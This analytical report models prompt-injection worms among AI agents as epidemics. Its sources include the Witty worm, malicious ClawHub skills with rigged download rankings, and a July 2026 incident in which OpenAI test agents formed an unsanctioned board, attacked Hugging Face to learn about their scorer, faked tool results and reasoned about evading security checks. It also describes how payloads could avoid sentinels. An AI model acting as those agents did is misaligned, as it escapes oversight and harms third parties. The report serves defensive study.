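A model provider can generate a payload that has never been used, confirm that it works and train the next model to resist it. Influenza vaccine makers have no real equivalent. They choose strains months before the season begins, mostly from those already circulating. Researchers can estimate from a virus's genes how well existing antibodies will recognise it, which helps them identify dangerous variants sooner, but a vaccine against a variant that has not yet appeared would be a guess.

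Training a model on a fixed set of attacks failed to protect it in tests by Nasr and colleagues. Citing earlier research on image recognition, they argue that training gives meaningful protection only if the search for attacks continues throughout, so that each attack exploits the model's current weaknesses. GPT-Red's contest with its defenders worked this way. OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to generate injections for GPT-5.6. By then GPT-Red was no longer learning, although it may still have adjusted its attacks to GPT-5.6's responses.

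Even this kind of training protects only against the kinds of attack the search covers. OpenAI decided to add self-replication to GPT-Red's goals after the June experiments. The company expects future models to resist such injections better because they will have been trained on them, but this prediction is not a test result. Antipov (2026), in *Prompt injection научилась размножаться через письма, файлы и комментарии к коду*, notes that OpenAI runs its experiments with attacking models in its most secure research clusters. This is a sensible precaution because anyone who stole such a model could use it to search for attacks.

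Training can also fix a known weakness only partly. An early version of GPT-Red found a class of direct injection that worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. OpenAI puts the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol below 10%, but an attacker who can try many times may still succeed.

A simple calculation shows how much faster than an attacker a provider must search to find every weakness first. Suppose a model has 100 separate weaknesses, the provider and an attacker both search for each of them at random, and the provider immediately fixes any it finds. If the provider searches nine times as fast as the attacker, it finds each weakness first with probability 0.9. The attacker still finds about ten of them first, and the chance that the provider finds all 100 first is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 40,000. If the provider searches a thousand times as fast, that chance rises to about 90%.

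A company with large data centres could conceivably have such a lead over a small criminal group. The fix for one weakness may also remove many similar ones. But several attackers together search faster than one, and a well-funded government might have its own system like GPT-Red.

The provider's greatest advantage is that it can search for exploits before release, while nobody else has access to the model. If the model is open, attackers gain the advantage after release, because they can download it and search in private for as long as people keep using it.

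## The Witty worm: outbreaks that start where the attacker chooses

An attacker with a working payload chooses where to release it, whereas epidemic models usually start an outbreak at a random host. Witty, a computer worm released in March 2004, appeared on more than 100 computers almost at once. Researchers still disagree about whether its author chose those computers.

### 110 computers in ten seconds

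Witty attacked security programs made by Internet Security Systems. These programs inspect network traffic for signs of attack, and a flaw in them let a single malicious packet take over the computer that inspected it. The infected computer then sent copies of the worm to random internet addresses and, after every 20,000 packets, tried to overwrite a small part of a disk. A fixed version of the software already existed, but Witty began to spread the day after the flaw became public.

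Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, tracked the outbreak using a large block of unused addresses, which received about one in every 256 packets the worm sent. They saw 110 infected computers in the first 10 seconds and 160 after 30 seconds. The worm then followed the usual S-shaped curve and reached most of the vulnerable computers after about 45 minutes. They put the total at 12,000 or fewer. Mikko (2004), in *Witty once more*, a post for the security company F-Secure, thought this was too low, because many infected computers crashed before anyone outside could see them or were hidden behind other firewalls.

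One copy of the worm could not have found 110 victims in 10 seconds by chance. With 12,000 vulnerable computers among about 4.3 billion addresses, about one in 360,000 randomly addressed packets would reach a vulnerable computer. At 970 packets per second, the average sending speed during the peak, one copy would take about six minutes on average to find a single victim. Shannon and Moore concluded that the attacker either had a list of vulnerable computers or already controlled some.

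Weaver and Ellis (2004), in *Analyzing the Attacker*, favoured the second explanation because the flaw was hard to detect from outside and nobody had reported a search for vulnerable computers beforehand. Weaver later changed his mind. Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005), in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, worked out the random numbers each copy of the worm had used. One computer at a European internet provider was running a different program and had probably launched the worm. At one US military site, 110 of the 135 infected computers appeared within the first 10 seconds. These 110 were running the ordinary worm, so they were probably victims on a prepared list.

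Errata Security (2014), a security blog, argues that there was no list of targets. In its account, the military computers were sensors that watched traffic to huge ranges of addresses. A sensor that watches 16 million addresses is 16 million times as likely to meet a random packet as a computer with one address, so the worm would reach the sensors first even without a list. The blog's main evidence is the padding at the end of the worm's packets, which contained leftover data from earlier victims. A list of 100 targets should have left about 100 different patterns in the padding, but there were only two.

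Kumar and colleagues rejected the sensor explanation because many of the early victims started sending before any worm packet had reached their own block of 65,536 addresses. But Errata Security says the army ran sensors at many bases from this one site's addresses. If so, the sensors were monitoring traffic elsewhere, and the absence of packets to their own block does not rule the explanation out. Errata Security's blog post has not been peer reviewed, but it addresses the main objection to the sensor explanation, so it is less certain than most accounts suggest that the attacker used a prepared list.

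### What a head start was worth

Even if the list was real, Weaver and Ellis call it "almost superfluous", since Witty would have spread worldwide in under two hours without it. A rough calculation supports this. Shannon and Moore give an average sending speed of 357 packets per second over the whole outbreak and 970 at the peak. At those speeds, an infected computer finds a new victim every 6 to 17 minutes early on, and the number infected doubles every 4 to 12 minutes. Going from one infected computer to 110 takes 6.8 doublings, so the early victims saved the worm about 30 to 80 minutes.

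The extra starting computers made almost no difference to whether Witty would take off. Half of the infected computers were still active after 12 hours, long enough for each to find at least 40 victims if most vulnerable computers were still uninfected. R0 was therefore far above 1, and a single starting computer would almost certainly have been enough.

The starting point matters much more for a payload that barely spreads or cannot sustain itself. It also matters more when hosts have fixed contacts. Witty could send a packet to almost any address, so apart from the sensors, one starting computer was about as good as another. An email assistant, by contrast, can infect only the agents that read its mail.

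### Random, ordinary and chosen starting points

Diseases usually enter a population through ordinary contact, for example when an infected traveller arrives. This is more likely to happen in a busy travel hub than in a village, because the hub receives far more visitors. An attacker's chosen starting point should therefore be compared with one reached through contact, which tends to be well connected, rather than with one picked at random.

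The example network, with its 200 hubs of 100 contacts each, shows how much this matters. At T = 0.02 the reproduction number is 35.4 × 0.02 = 0.71. An infected agent with k contacts infects kT of them on average, and each of those leads to 1/(1 − R) infections in total, itself included. The mean size of the whole outbreak is therefore

1 + kT/(1 − R).

For a hub this is 1 + 2/0.29, or about 7.9. The table also gives the probability, calculated from Newman's equations, of a large outbreak at T = 0.1, where R is 3.5.

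| First agent infected | Mean outbreak at T = 0.02 | Chance of a large outbreak at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 1.3 | 15% |
| Agent chosen at random | 1.4 | 17% |
| Agent reached through a random contact | 3.5 | 44% |
| Hub | 7.9 | 98% |

An outbreak that an attacker starts at a hub infects more than five times as many agents as one that starts at random, but only about twice as many as one that arrives through ordinary contact. Models that start outbreaks at a random host therefore overstate the attacker's advantage and underestimate the size of natural outbreaks.

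The epidemic threshold is the same in every row, because it depends only on what happens after the first few infections. The starting point also has little effect on how far a large outbreak spreads. At T = 0.1, a large outbreak reaches about 17% of agents whether or not it began at a hub, since any outbreak that grows soon reaches the hubs. So above the threshold, the starting point mainly changes the chance of a large outbreak, and below the threshold, where outbreaks stay small, it mainly changes their size.

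### Many seeds below the threshold

An attacker can also start in many places at once. If the attacker seeds all 200 hubs at T = 0.02 and each causes a separate outbreak of 7.9 agents, the total is about 1,570, or 16% of the population. That is an upper limit because the outbreaks overlap. A lone hub causes most of its further infections by infecting other hubs, which in this case are already infected.

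Newman's approach can be adapted to allow for the overlap by treating the seeds as infected from the start.

| Number of seeds | Total infected, random seeds | Total infected, hub seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 7.9 |
| 20 | 28 | 113 |
| 200 | 267 | 473 |

Seeding all the hubs infects about 470 agents in total, or 4.7% of the population, including every agent that handles a lot of messages. This is less than a third of the upper limit but 60 times the outbreak from a single hub. An R below 1 therefore rules out self-sustaining spread but not large harm, because an attacker can make up for weak spread by seeding more agents.

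Defences that only reduce transmission are less useful here. Halving T to 0.01 lowers the total from 473 to about 334, but no reduction in T can bring it below 200, because the attacker infected 200 agents directly. To get below that number, the defender has to make the seeding harder.

### Malicious skills in agent marketplaces

Seeding hubs is a practical threat only if attackers can reach them. An outsider may not know which agent in a company handles the most mail, but can easily find an assistant that answers a published support address. Public marketplaces for skills, the add-ons that AgentWorm used as one of its routes, are more exposed because one popular skill can reach every agent that installs it.

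Attackers began using ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw agents, within weeks of its launch. An account only had to be a week old to publish there. *ClawHavoc* (2026), a report by the security company Koi, found that 341 of the marketplace's 2,857 skills were malicious, and that 335 of these seemed to belong to one campaign. By 16 February, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that another security company, Antiy, had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February, and that one of these accounts had published 677.

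The counts of malicious skills differ because the studies used different methods. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed only 76 on ClawHub, but its researchers checked each one by hand and didn't have time to review everything their scanner flagged. They too saw attackers upload many skills at a time.

Other marketplaces looked much cleaner. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 98,380 skills listed on two registries in January and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16%, compared with 12% in Koi's first count. Their test was stricter, because it required suspicious behaviour when the skill ran, and their registries mostly listed skills from public code repositories. More than half of the 157 came from one attacker. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) flagged none of the 2,512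 skills it examined on the Skills.sh marketplace. ClawHub was therefore unusually bad in early 2026, and its rates shouldn't be applied to marketplaces in general.

A popular malicious skill is better evidence that attackers reached a hub than a large number of malicious skills that most agents may never install. Meller (2026), in *From magic to malware*, found that the most downloaded skill on ClawHub at the time contained instructions for users to install a supposed requirement that was really password-stealing software. In the campaign that Antiy traced, attackers inflated download counts and ratings so that their skills ranked above legitimate ones.

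Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes a test of such manipulation. The company's researchers published a skill that reported only the user's name and network domain, then exploited a flaw in ClawHub to raise its download count until it ranked first in its category. Agents ran it about 3,900 times in six days, in more than 50 cities. Some agents probably ran it more than once, so the number of machines was lower. When the researchers asked their own OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for email and calendars, it picked theirs because of its high score.

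In a marketplace, an attacker can publish a skill that nobody uses and turn it into a hub by manipulating the ranking. Epidemic models have no counterpart to this because they take the network of contacts as given, so an attacker can at most choose the best starting point in it.

None of these cases was an epidemic. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from public sources for *MalSkillBench* and found that 81% came from two accounts. Most of the skills contained instructions to install a fake requirement that carried ordinary malware, and few attacked the agent's own instructions. The skills stole passwords and cryptocurrency but did not make agents pass anything on. They are evidence that attackers can reach many agents at once, but not that a self-replicating payload would spread from those agents to others.

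Such a payload could do damage even if it spread poorly between agents. In the AgentWorm trials, infection through a marketplace succeeded 82% of the time. If 500 randomly placed agents in the example network installed a poisoned skill, that rate would produce 410 seeds. At T = 0.02, these would lead to about 530 infections in total. Most of the harm would come from the marketplace rather than from agents infecting one another, which may be why criminals have not bothered with self-replication.

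### The drawbacks of attacking a hub

Hubs are also the places defenders know best. A marketplace operator can see which skills are popular, and Meller advises operators to review the top-ranked ones. Within 24 hours of being told, ClawHub fixed the flaw that Silverfort had exploited, and the registries removed all 157 skills that Liu and colleagues reported.

On the example network at T = 0.02, an outbreak from a hub is about six times as large as one from an ordinary agent. An attacker with only one attempt should therefore aim at a hub unless better guarding makes it more than about six times as hard to infect. An attacker with many attempts can target both hubs and ordinary agents.

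ClawHub's experience suggests that guarding a hub is difficult. After the first campaigns, the marketplace began scanning skills for malware. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that the scanners had not blocked. One was available for download in mid-May even though another company had publicly reported it in March. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. One of the five was a financial adviser that fetched its list of recommended products from the publisher's website whenever an agent used it. The publisher could therefore change what every installed copy recommended without uploading anything new for the scanners to check.

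Starting at a hub can also expose an attack sooner, especially when the payload usually fails. At T = 0.02, a hub that sends the payload to its 100 contacts infects two of them on average and leaves copies with the other 98. If each of those copies independently has a 1% chance of being reported, the chance of at least one report is about 63%. It is about 4% if the attack starts at an ordinary agent with four contacts. An attacker who wants to stay hidden, perhaps to reach one particular agent, may do better to start at an ordinary agent and accept slower spread.

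This advantage depends on someone noticing the failed copies and recognizing what they are. Agents often discard a strange message without telling anyone, and a report about one message may not be enough for the defender to trace it to the hub that sent it.

Security software can also give attackers a way in. Witty infected only computers with security software installed, entering through the part of that software that inspected traffic. The network sensors were especially exposed because they read packets addressed to thousands or millions of other computers. A language model that screens a company's incoming mail is similarly exposed because it reads more text from strangers than any other agent there. If it can also send messages or change settings, it may be a better target for an attacker than the agents it protects.

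## The July 2026 message board: quarantine, contact tracing and sentinels

Filters and model updates are meant to stop a payload from working. Early in an epidemic, health authorities often have neither a vaccine nor a cure, so they isolate infected people, trace their contacts and watch for new cases. Operators can do the same with agents. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 left an unusually detailed record of how more than a thousand agents came into contact.

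### 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned board

In early July, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from a cybersecurity test, intending each agent to work alone. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task began leaving messages in storage that the agents shared, and other agents found them and replied.

OpenAI later let two staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one researcher from Redwood Research spend six days at the company examining the records. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had used the board by 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

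According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents' actions were a by-product of their attempts to solve the test. No outside attacker had planted a payload. Most of the agents were trying to find out from Hugging Face's systems how the test's automatic scorer worked. About 95% of them ran the same internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

Participation in the attack grew as quickly as an epidemic might. Of 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined. But a shared goal can produce the same growth curve as infection. METR had a language model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives: 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 25 were responding to an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help other agents. METR did not check these classifications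 in detail. If the figures are roughly right, the board mostly gave agents a new way to pursue a goal they already had, whereas a prompt-borne exploit gives an agent the attacker's goal. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how contagious a payload would be, but it shows how well investigators can trace contacts between agents.

### Taking over another agent's unsafe work

The Tencent study that treated agent sessions as hosts, published in September 2026, tested more directly whether one agent's behaviour can change another's. Wu and colleagues cite the message board as their motivation and say contagion requires both a path between agents and a recipient that adopts what it receives.

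Wu and colleagues examined 14 cases of publicly available software for testing agents, looking for paths between runs. In one, two supposedly separate runs could exchange data using only the tools that an agent normally has. The researchers sent three freshly generated markers from one run to the other, and all three arrived intact. They had to give the receiving run the sender's address, so the test does not show that an agent would find the path unaided. The transfer failed in a different system that gave each run its own network. Some tests of web-browsing agents also share accounts and databases, so one run might leave material for another that starts after it has finished. The researchers saw this possibility in the source code but did not test it.

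To test adoption, the researchers wrote 20 scenarios, including a software release, a refund and a request for medical information. An agent took over work in which its predecessor had proposed a prohibited action but not carried it out. The second agent's only new instruction was to continue, and the researchers counted harm only if it carried out the action. They compared the results with those from an ordinary task and from a direct request for the same harmful action.

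| Model | Ordinary task | Direct harmful request | Unsafe work already under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Harm rose from 0–5% on ordinary tasks to 40–95% after exposure to an unsafe trajectory. Much of this rise comes from the harmful request itself, which was still in the history that the second agent read. Comparing with the direct request better measures what the inherited work added, and that difference ranges from 5 to 45 percentage points. For Qwen, it is one scenario out of 20.

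Each percentage comes from one run of each scenario. Even a model that caused no harm in 20 ordinary tasks could have a true rate of up to about 14%, so the baseline is too imprecise to show how often agents go wrong on their own. A single modified model with weakened refusals wrote all the unsafe trajectories, and naturally occurring ones might be more or less persuasive. Every trial involved only one handover. Wu and colleagues did not show an agent finding a path, passing on an unsafe plan and causing the next agent to do the same, so their percentages cannot serve as a value of R.

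The proposed action seems to have mattered more than the reasoning that led to it. When the researchers cut the trajectories short, GLM-5.3-Flash caused harm in 6 of 60 runs, and in all six the remaining text included a complete command. DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused no harm in its 60 shortened runs, but it completed none of them safely. It timed out in 22 and left the other 38 unresolved, so an operator who counted only harmful actions would wrongly conclude that it had resisted.

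These results suggest that operators should remove proposed actions when one agent hands work to another, or make the second agent get permission again. Wu and colleagues recommend getting permission again, but they tested neither measure as a defence.

### Detecting an agent before it infects another

Isolating an agent prevents only the infections it would have caused afterwards. *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (Fraser and colleagues, 2004) showed that the success of isolation and contact tracing depends heavily on how much transmission happens before symptoms appear. This helps explain why health authorities could stop SARS in 2003, because people with SARS were most infectious after they became visibly ill. Influenza is much harder to stop this way.

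A simplified version of their criterion uses two quantities. Let θ be the share of transmission that happens before detection, and let ε be the efficacy of isolation, meaning the share of later transmission that it prevents. Isolation can act only on the remaining share, 1 − θ, so

R = R0[1 − ε(1 − θ)].

Suppose that R0 = 4 and ε = 0.8. If detection is immediate, θ = 0 and R is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, so outbreaks die out. If 30% of transmission happens before detection (θ = 0.3), R is 4 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.7) = 1.76, and outbreaks can grow. Even perfect isolation (ε = 1) would then leave R at 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, so better isolation alone cannot bring R below 1.

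With perfect isolation the formula becomes R = R0θ, the mean number of infections a host causes before detection. The defender therefore has to detect infected agents before they infect, on average, one other agent each. In the AgentWorm projection, an infected agent causes 2.0 to 4.2 new infections per cycle, so the defender would have to detect it within about half a cycle for the most resistant model and a quarter of a cycle for the least resistant. A detector that looks for harmful actions would also miss agents that pass on a payload without executing it, and all transmission from those agents counts towards θ.

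An average θ can mislead in the same way as a shared filter's average efficacy. If a detector flags 70% of payloads immediately and never flags the other 30%, the average R is still 1.76, but an attacker who can test payloads against the detector will release one for which R is 4.

θ also covers everything that happens until somebody isolates the agent, which can be much later than the first warning. The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI, the alert that led the company to its own agents came on 19 July, and it began shutting down the runs after investigating that alert, so for the purpose of stopping that attack, θ was effectively 1. An internal team had already seen an agent using a message board in late May, and responders found one again on 27 June. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders of its response did not see the significance of the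 agents' communication.

### Quarantine

An operator can isolate agents much faster than a health authority can isolate people. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of internal research models. It found one more version of the model running and shut that down on 29 July.

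By then, OpenAI had extended the quarantine from one test to a whole family of models. Health authorities usually quarantine people who have had contact with an infected person. But copies of the same model are likely to be susceptible to the same exploit, so operators have a reason to isolate other copies even with no known contact, since some may already have been exposed through an unknown path.

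Quarantine also stops useful work. OpenAI's model was an internal research model with no customers, whereas a company that relies on agents to answer its mail would lose much more from a shutdown. Isolating only the contacts of infected agents interrupts less work but still stops many healthy agents. On the example network of 10,000 agents at T = 0.1, an agent infected through a contact has about 35 further contacts and infects 3.5 of them. Quarantining all of these contacts would stop about nine healthy agents for every infected one.

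False alarms add to the disruption even when there is no outbreak. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of healthy agents each day, it will isolate 100 of the 10,000. *Agent-Native Immune System* (Shen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the rate of such mistaken interventions, which it calls the autoimmunity rate.

A partial quarantine may be enough. An operator could let a suspected agent continue its task but hold its outgoing messages and block it from writing to shared files. Wu and colleagues suggest suspending messages and revoking permission for pending actions. Such restrictions would stop transmission as well as a full shutdown if they covered every route by which the agent could pass on the payload. The operator could also save the agent's state and resume the agent after an inspection. A false alarm would then only delay the task, though some tasks cannot wait.

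Quarantine is most useful when the defender knows which agents are infected but cannot yet recognise the payload. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore et al., 2003) modelled two ways of containing computer worms: blocking the addresses of infected computers and filtering traffic by its content. Filtering gave defenders more time to react, because one filter stops every copy of a worm, while an address list needs a new entry for each infected computer. Both required a fast automatic response across much of the internet. An agent provider can deploy either measure across its own service without asking anyone else. An attacker can evade a content filter by rewording the payload, but an operator who is already holding an infected agent's messages will hold the reworded ones too.

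### Contact tracing

Contact tracers rely largely on what patients remember. METR had almost all of the board's contents and about 1,300 transcripts, which recorded the agents' actions and reasoning step by step.

Searching for signs of the attack missed most of the relevant activity. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts selected this way, which contained only about 30% of that activity. A later search for any agent that had interacted with the board, whether or not it seemed to have taken part in the attack, returned 1,196 transcripts. To check this larger collection, the investigators picked 100 messages at random. They identified the agent responsible for 99 of them and found the exact action that had produced the message for 93.

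The first search was like looking for people with symptoms, and it missed most of the activity. The second was like looking for everyone exposed. It missed very little, but the investigators could run it only because they already knew about the board.

The isolation formula can include tracing. Suppose that tracing finds a share c of newly infected agents before they infect anyone. Those agents cause no transmission before isolation, so θ falls to (1 − c)θ and

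R = R0[1 − ε(1 − (1 − c)θ)].

With R0 = 4, ε = 0.8 and θ = 0.3, tracing has to find about 79% of newly infected agents to reduce R to 1. Tracing as incomplete as the first search (c = 0.3) would reduce R only from 1.76 to 1.47, while tracing as complete as the second (c = 0.99) would reduce it to 0.81. If isolation were perfect (ε = 1), tracing one in six newly infected agents would be enough, so a defender may gain more from closing gaps in the quarantine than from tracing more contacts.

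These comparisons are rough because METR measured how much activity the searches covered, not how many infected agents they found. The comparisons also leave out the time the work took. The investigators received the larger collection on 15 August, more than a month after the attack, but c includes only agents found before they infect others. To find agents that early, an operator would need automatic tracing while the agents are running.

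Even very good logs miss some contacts. Agents also communicated through other parts of the shared service and through outside sites, although METR believes these channels carried a small minority of the relevant messages. Resets had erased part of some transcripts. Payloads in stored files are even harder to trace, because a file can connect two agents that never run at the same time. According to OpenAI, on 19 July agents running a different model recovered and used material that agents in the earlier incident had left in storage.

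Infected agents may also falsify the records. Agents had faked tool results in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases METR found were small, easily spotted tests of ways to fool the scorer, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. Logs for tracing therefore have to be kept where the agents cannot change them.

After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents began using cryptographic signatures and sent 429 signed messages. An operator could require signatures from the start. Signatures would show which agent sent a message, but not whether that agent was infected.

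Another difficulty is that agents running the same model may have the same idea independently. METR traced the use of personal mailboxes on the board and found two agents that had apparently each invented them. The first clear case of copying came later, when an agent looked at another's mailbox and then made its own. Message boards also arose more than once. The main board's founder started it without knowing that another board had already been active for about five hours. OpenAI had unintentionally cleared an earlier board when it rebuilt the shared service, and agents started new ones within about two days of the tests resuming.

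A tracer who followed every contact of one founder could therefore miss outbreaks that began separately. If R is 0.8, each independent start leads to an average of 1/(1 − 0.8), or five, affected agents. Tracing can lower R but not the number of starts. A deliberate exploit would produce a similar pattern if the attacker released the payload in several places.

Tracing can at least reveal which agents have the most influence. One agent on the board acted as a coordinator and gave others hundreds of assignments. METR examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. Early on 12 July, for an unknown reason, many agents stopped at the same time, including all eleven that METR ranked as the main coordinators of the attack. Activity on the board then fell sharply, but because so many other agents stopped too, this doesn't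 show that removing the coordinators alone would have been enough.

### Sentinels

Health authorities detect outbreaks sooner by regularly testing selected people or animals. An operator could use sentinel agents in the same way, but ordinary agents cannot be relied on to report what they see. METR searched all its transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human to the hacking or cheating. It found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone. Some thought reporting was not part of their task, and others saw no way to do it. One agent recognised another's activity as malicious and refused to take part, but refusing does not warn anyone. A sentinel therefore needs software that reports suspicious messages automatically, whatever the model decides.

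One kind of sentinel is a decoy, an agent with no real work. Other agents have no legitimate reason to send it instructions, so any that arrive are suspicious, and it should raise few false alarms. But a decoy is useful only if a payload reaches it early, and an agent that other agents don't need to contact may be one of the last to receive anything.

Well-connected agents receive payloads sooner, so they can serve as sentinels. Christakis and Fowler (2010), in *Social Network Sensors for Early Detection of Contagious Outbreaks*, found a way to choose sentinels without mapping the whole network. They asked randomly chosen Harvard students to name friends, then tracked influenza in both groups. The outbreak among the friends came about two weeks earlier than among the randomly chosen students. People with many contacts are more likely to be named as friends, just as they are more likely to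 be infected.

The same method would work even better on the example network, where a third of contacts lead to a hub. The table compares three ways of choosing 20 sentinels from the 10,000 agents. It assumes that each infection arrives through a random contact and that a sentinel reports its own infection immediately.

| Choice of sentinels | Mean contacts per sentinel | Infections, on average, until one reaches a sentinel |
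|---|---|---|
| Random agents | 6 | 500 |
| Random contacts of random agents | 36 | about 80 |
| Hubs | 100 | about 30 |

If the outbreak doubles every hour, monitoring 20 hubs would detect it about four hours earlier than monitoring 20 random agents. A company that knows which of its agents exchange messages can choose the hubs directly. The friends method would be more useful across several companies, none of which can see the whole network.

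A sentinel that reports any payload it receives would give even earlier warning than one that reports only its own infection, but it would have to recognise the payload, which filters often fail to do. A sentinel that reports only after it starts behaving strangely doesn't need to recognise the payload, but it must be susceptible to it. If all the agents run one model, a sentinel running that model will respond to the payload much as the others do. A mixed population needs sentinels for each model, because an outbreak among agents running the most vulnerable model might not infect agents running other models.

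Attackers may learn to avoid sentinels. They might recognize a decoy by its little message history or lack of real files, and they lose nothing by leaving it alone. Evasion does not require an outside attacker. METR found that the agents in the July incident often reasoned about how to get around automated security checks, but seldom about hiding from people.

Avoiding hubs reduces a payload's spread much more than avoiding decoys does. Suppose a payload on the example network tells agents never to send it to a hub. An ordinary agent infected through a contact has three further contacts, but on average only about two of them are ordinary. At T = 0.1, R would fall from 3.5 to 0.2 and the outbreak would die out. A highly contagious payload could still spread without reaching a monitored hub, because at T = 0.6, R among the ordinary agents would be about 1.2.

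## Networks with hubs: which threshold results hold

Infections soon reach hubs, which makes hubs good sentinels but also makes outbreaks harder to prevent. In the early 2000s physicists concluded that idealised networks with extremely large hubs have no epidemic threshold. If the same were true of agent networks, making a model more resistant could not rule out an outbreak unless the resistance was perfect. But the result depends on several assumptions, and agent populations meet only some of them.

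### The vanishing threshold and finite populations

The result applies to scale-free networks, where the share of hosts with k contacts is proportional to k⁻ᵃ, with a between 2 and 3. Larger networks of this kind have larger hubs, so ⟨k²⟩ increases without limit as the network grows, and the threshold approaches zero. If a is above 3, very large hubs are so rare that ⟨k²⟩ stays finite and the SIR threshold stays above zero.

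Every real population is finite and therefore has a threshold, but it may be too low to offer much protection. In *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani calculated that for a = 2.5, the threshold is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of hosts, so a network has to be a thousand times as large for the threshold to fall tenfold. By their formula, a network of 10,000 hosts has about a seventh of the threshold it would have if all hosts had the same number of contacts. The ratio is about the same for the example network of 10,000 agents, which has a threshold of 0.028.

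*MoltGraph* (2026) followed 11,874 agents on Moltbook for 30 days and estimated power-law exponents for the distribution of their contacts. The estimates ranged from 1.95 to 2.83, mostly in the range where the threshold vanishes. However, the power law fitted the data poorly, so the study concludes only that a few agents have far more contacts than most. The top 1% of agents had 10–12% of the connections, compared with 17% in the example network. Moltbook is a public forum, and agents inside a company may have quite different patterns of contact.

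The theory also assumes that contacts are random, so about a third of a hub's contacts on the example network are other hubs. But *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that well-connected agents on Moltbook mostly interact with poorly connected ones. If no hubs on the example network were in contact with each other, the branching factor would fall from 35.4 to 13.1 and the threshold would rise from 0.028 to 0.077.

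Clustering, where a host's contacts are also in contact with one another, can raise the threshold too. *Epidemic threshold in structured scale-free networks* reports a finite threshold in scale-free networks with strong clustering and correlated numbers of contacts. These effects can make a population safer than the random-network formula predicts, but it still isn't safe to ignore the hubs, because even 0.077 is well below the threshold of 0.2 for a population in which every agent has six contacts.

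### Hubs that send no more than other agents

The vanishing threshold also requires hubs to infect each contact with the same probability as other hosts do. An infected agent with 100 contacts then infects 25 times as many others as an agent with four.

In *Epidemic spreading on heterogeneous networks with identical infectivity*, Yang, Wang and colleagues instead let every infected host make the same number of contacts, A, in each time step. The threshold was then 1/A, no matter how unevenly connections were distributed among hosts, and in simulations it did not fall as the network grew. Hubs still became infected early, but they no longer spread the disease more than other hosts.

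The calculations in *Mind Viruses* and the AgentWorm projection also assume that every agent has the same number of contacts. They can therefore be valid on a network with hubs, as long as the hubs send no more messages than other agents.

An operator can partly enforce this condition by limiting how many messages an agent may send. Suppose an infected agent infects c others on average if they are all susceptible, regardless of how many contacts it has. An agent with k contacts then infects each of them with probability c/k. Averaging over agents reached through a contact gives

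R = c(1 − 1/⟨k⟩),

or 0.83c on the example network. The hubs' large numbers of contacts no longer matter, because ⟨k²⟩ has dropped out. At T = 0.1, an ordinary agent with four contacts has c = 0.4. If the hubs were limited to the same number, R would fall from 3.5 to 0.33.

Such a strict limit would make most hubs useless, since an assistant that handles a department's mail has to answer many people. A looser limit that halved the hubs' transmissibility would still reduce R to 1.9. An hourly limit may achieve less if infections last for weeks, because a hub would eventually reach all its contacts. Wu and colleagues include limited capacity, repeated contacts and policy restrictions among the reasons the threshold in a real deployment can differ from the one in their model.

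### Shared files and message boards

Some of the busiest points in an agent network are the boards where agents post, rather than the agents themselves. On Moltbook, the ten largest boards contained 85.1% of all posts, according to *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026). A board runs no model, so it can't follow a payload's instructions, but it can carry the payload from one agent to many others. In the larger simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, files alone carried the infection to 60–80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, through chains of up to eight hops.

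Newman solved a similar problem for a disease that passes only between men and women. Its threshold depends on the product of the two transmissibilities, from men to women and from women to men. For agents and shared stores, let w be the probability that an infected agent puts a working copy of the payload into a given store that it uses, and r the probability that the copy infects a given user of that store. If an agent infected through one store uses u other stores on average, and each of those has v other users, the number of agents it infects is

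R = w × r × u × v.

Suppose every agent uses two stores and every store has 100 users. Then u = 1 and v = 99, so R is above 1 if w × r is more than about 1%. Resetting infected agents sooner lowers w and cleaning the stores more often lowers r, and halving either one halves R.

A store therefore acts as a hub when many agents both write to it and read from it. A tool server that agents can't change has w = 0. An attacker who poisons the server could still infect thousands of agents, but those agents could not infect others through it. A log that many agents write to but none read has r = 0. If each agent uses only one store, u = 0 and an outbreak cannot spread beyond the users of the store where it began.

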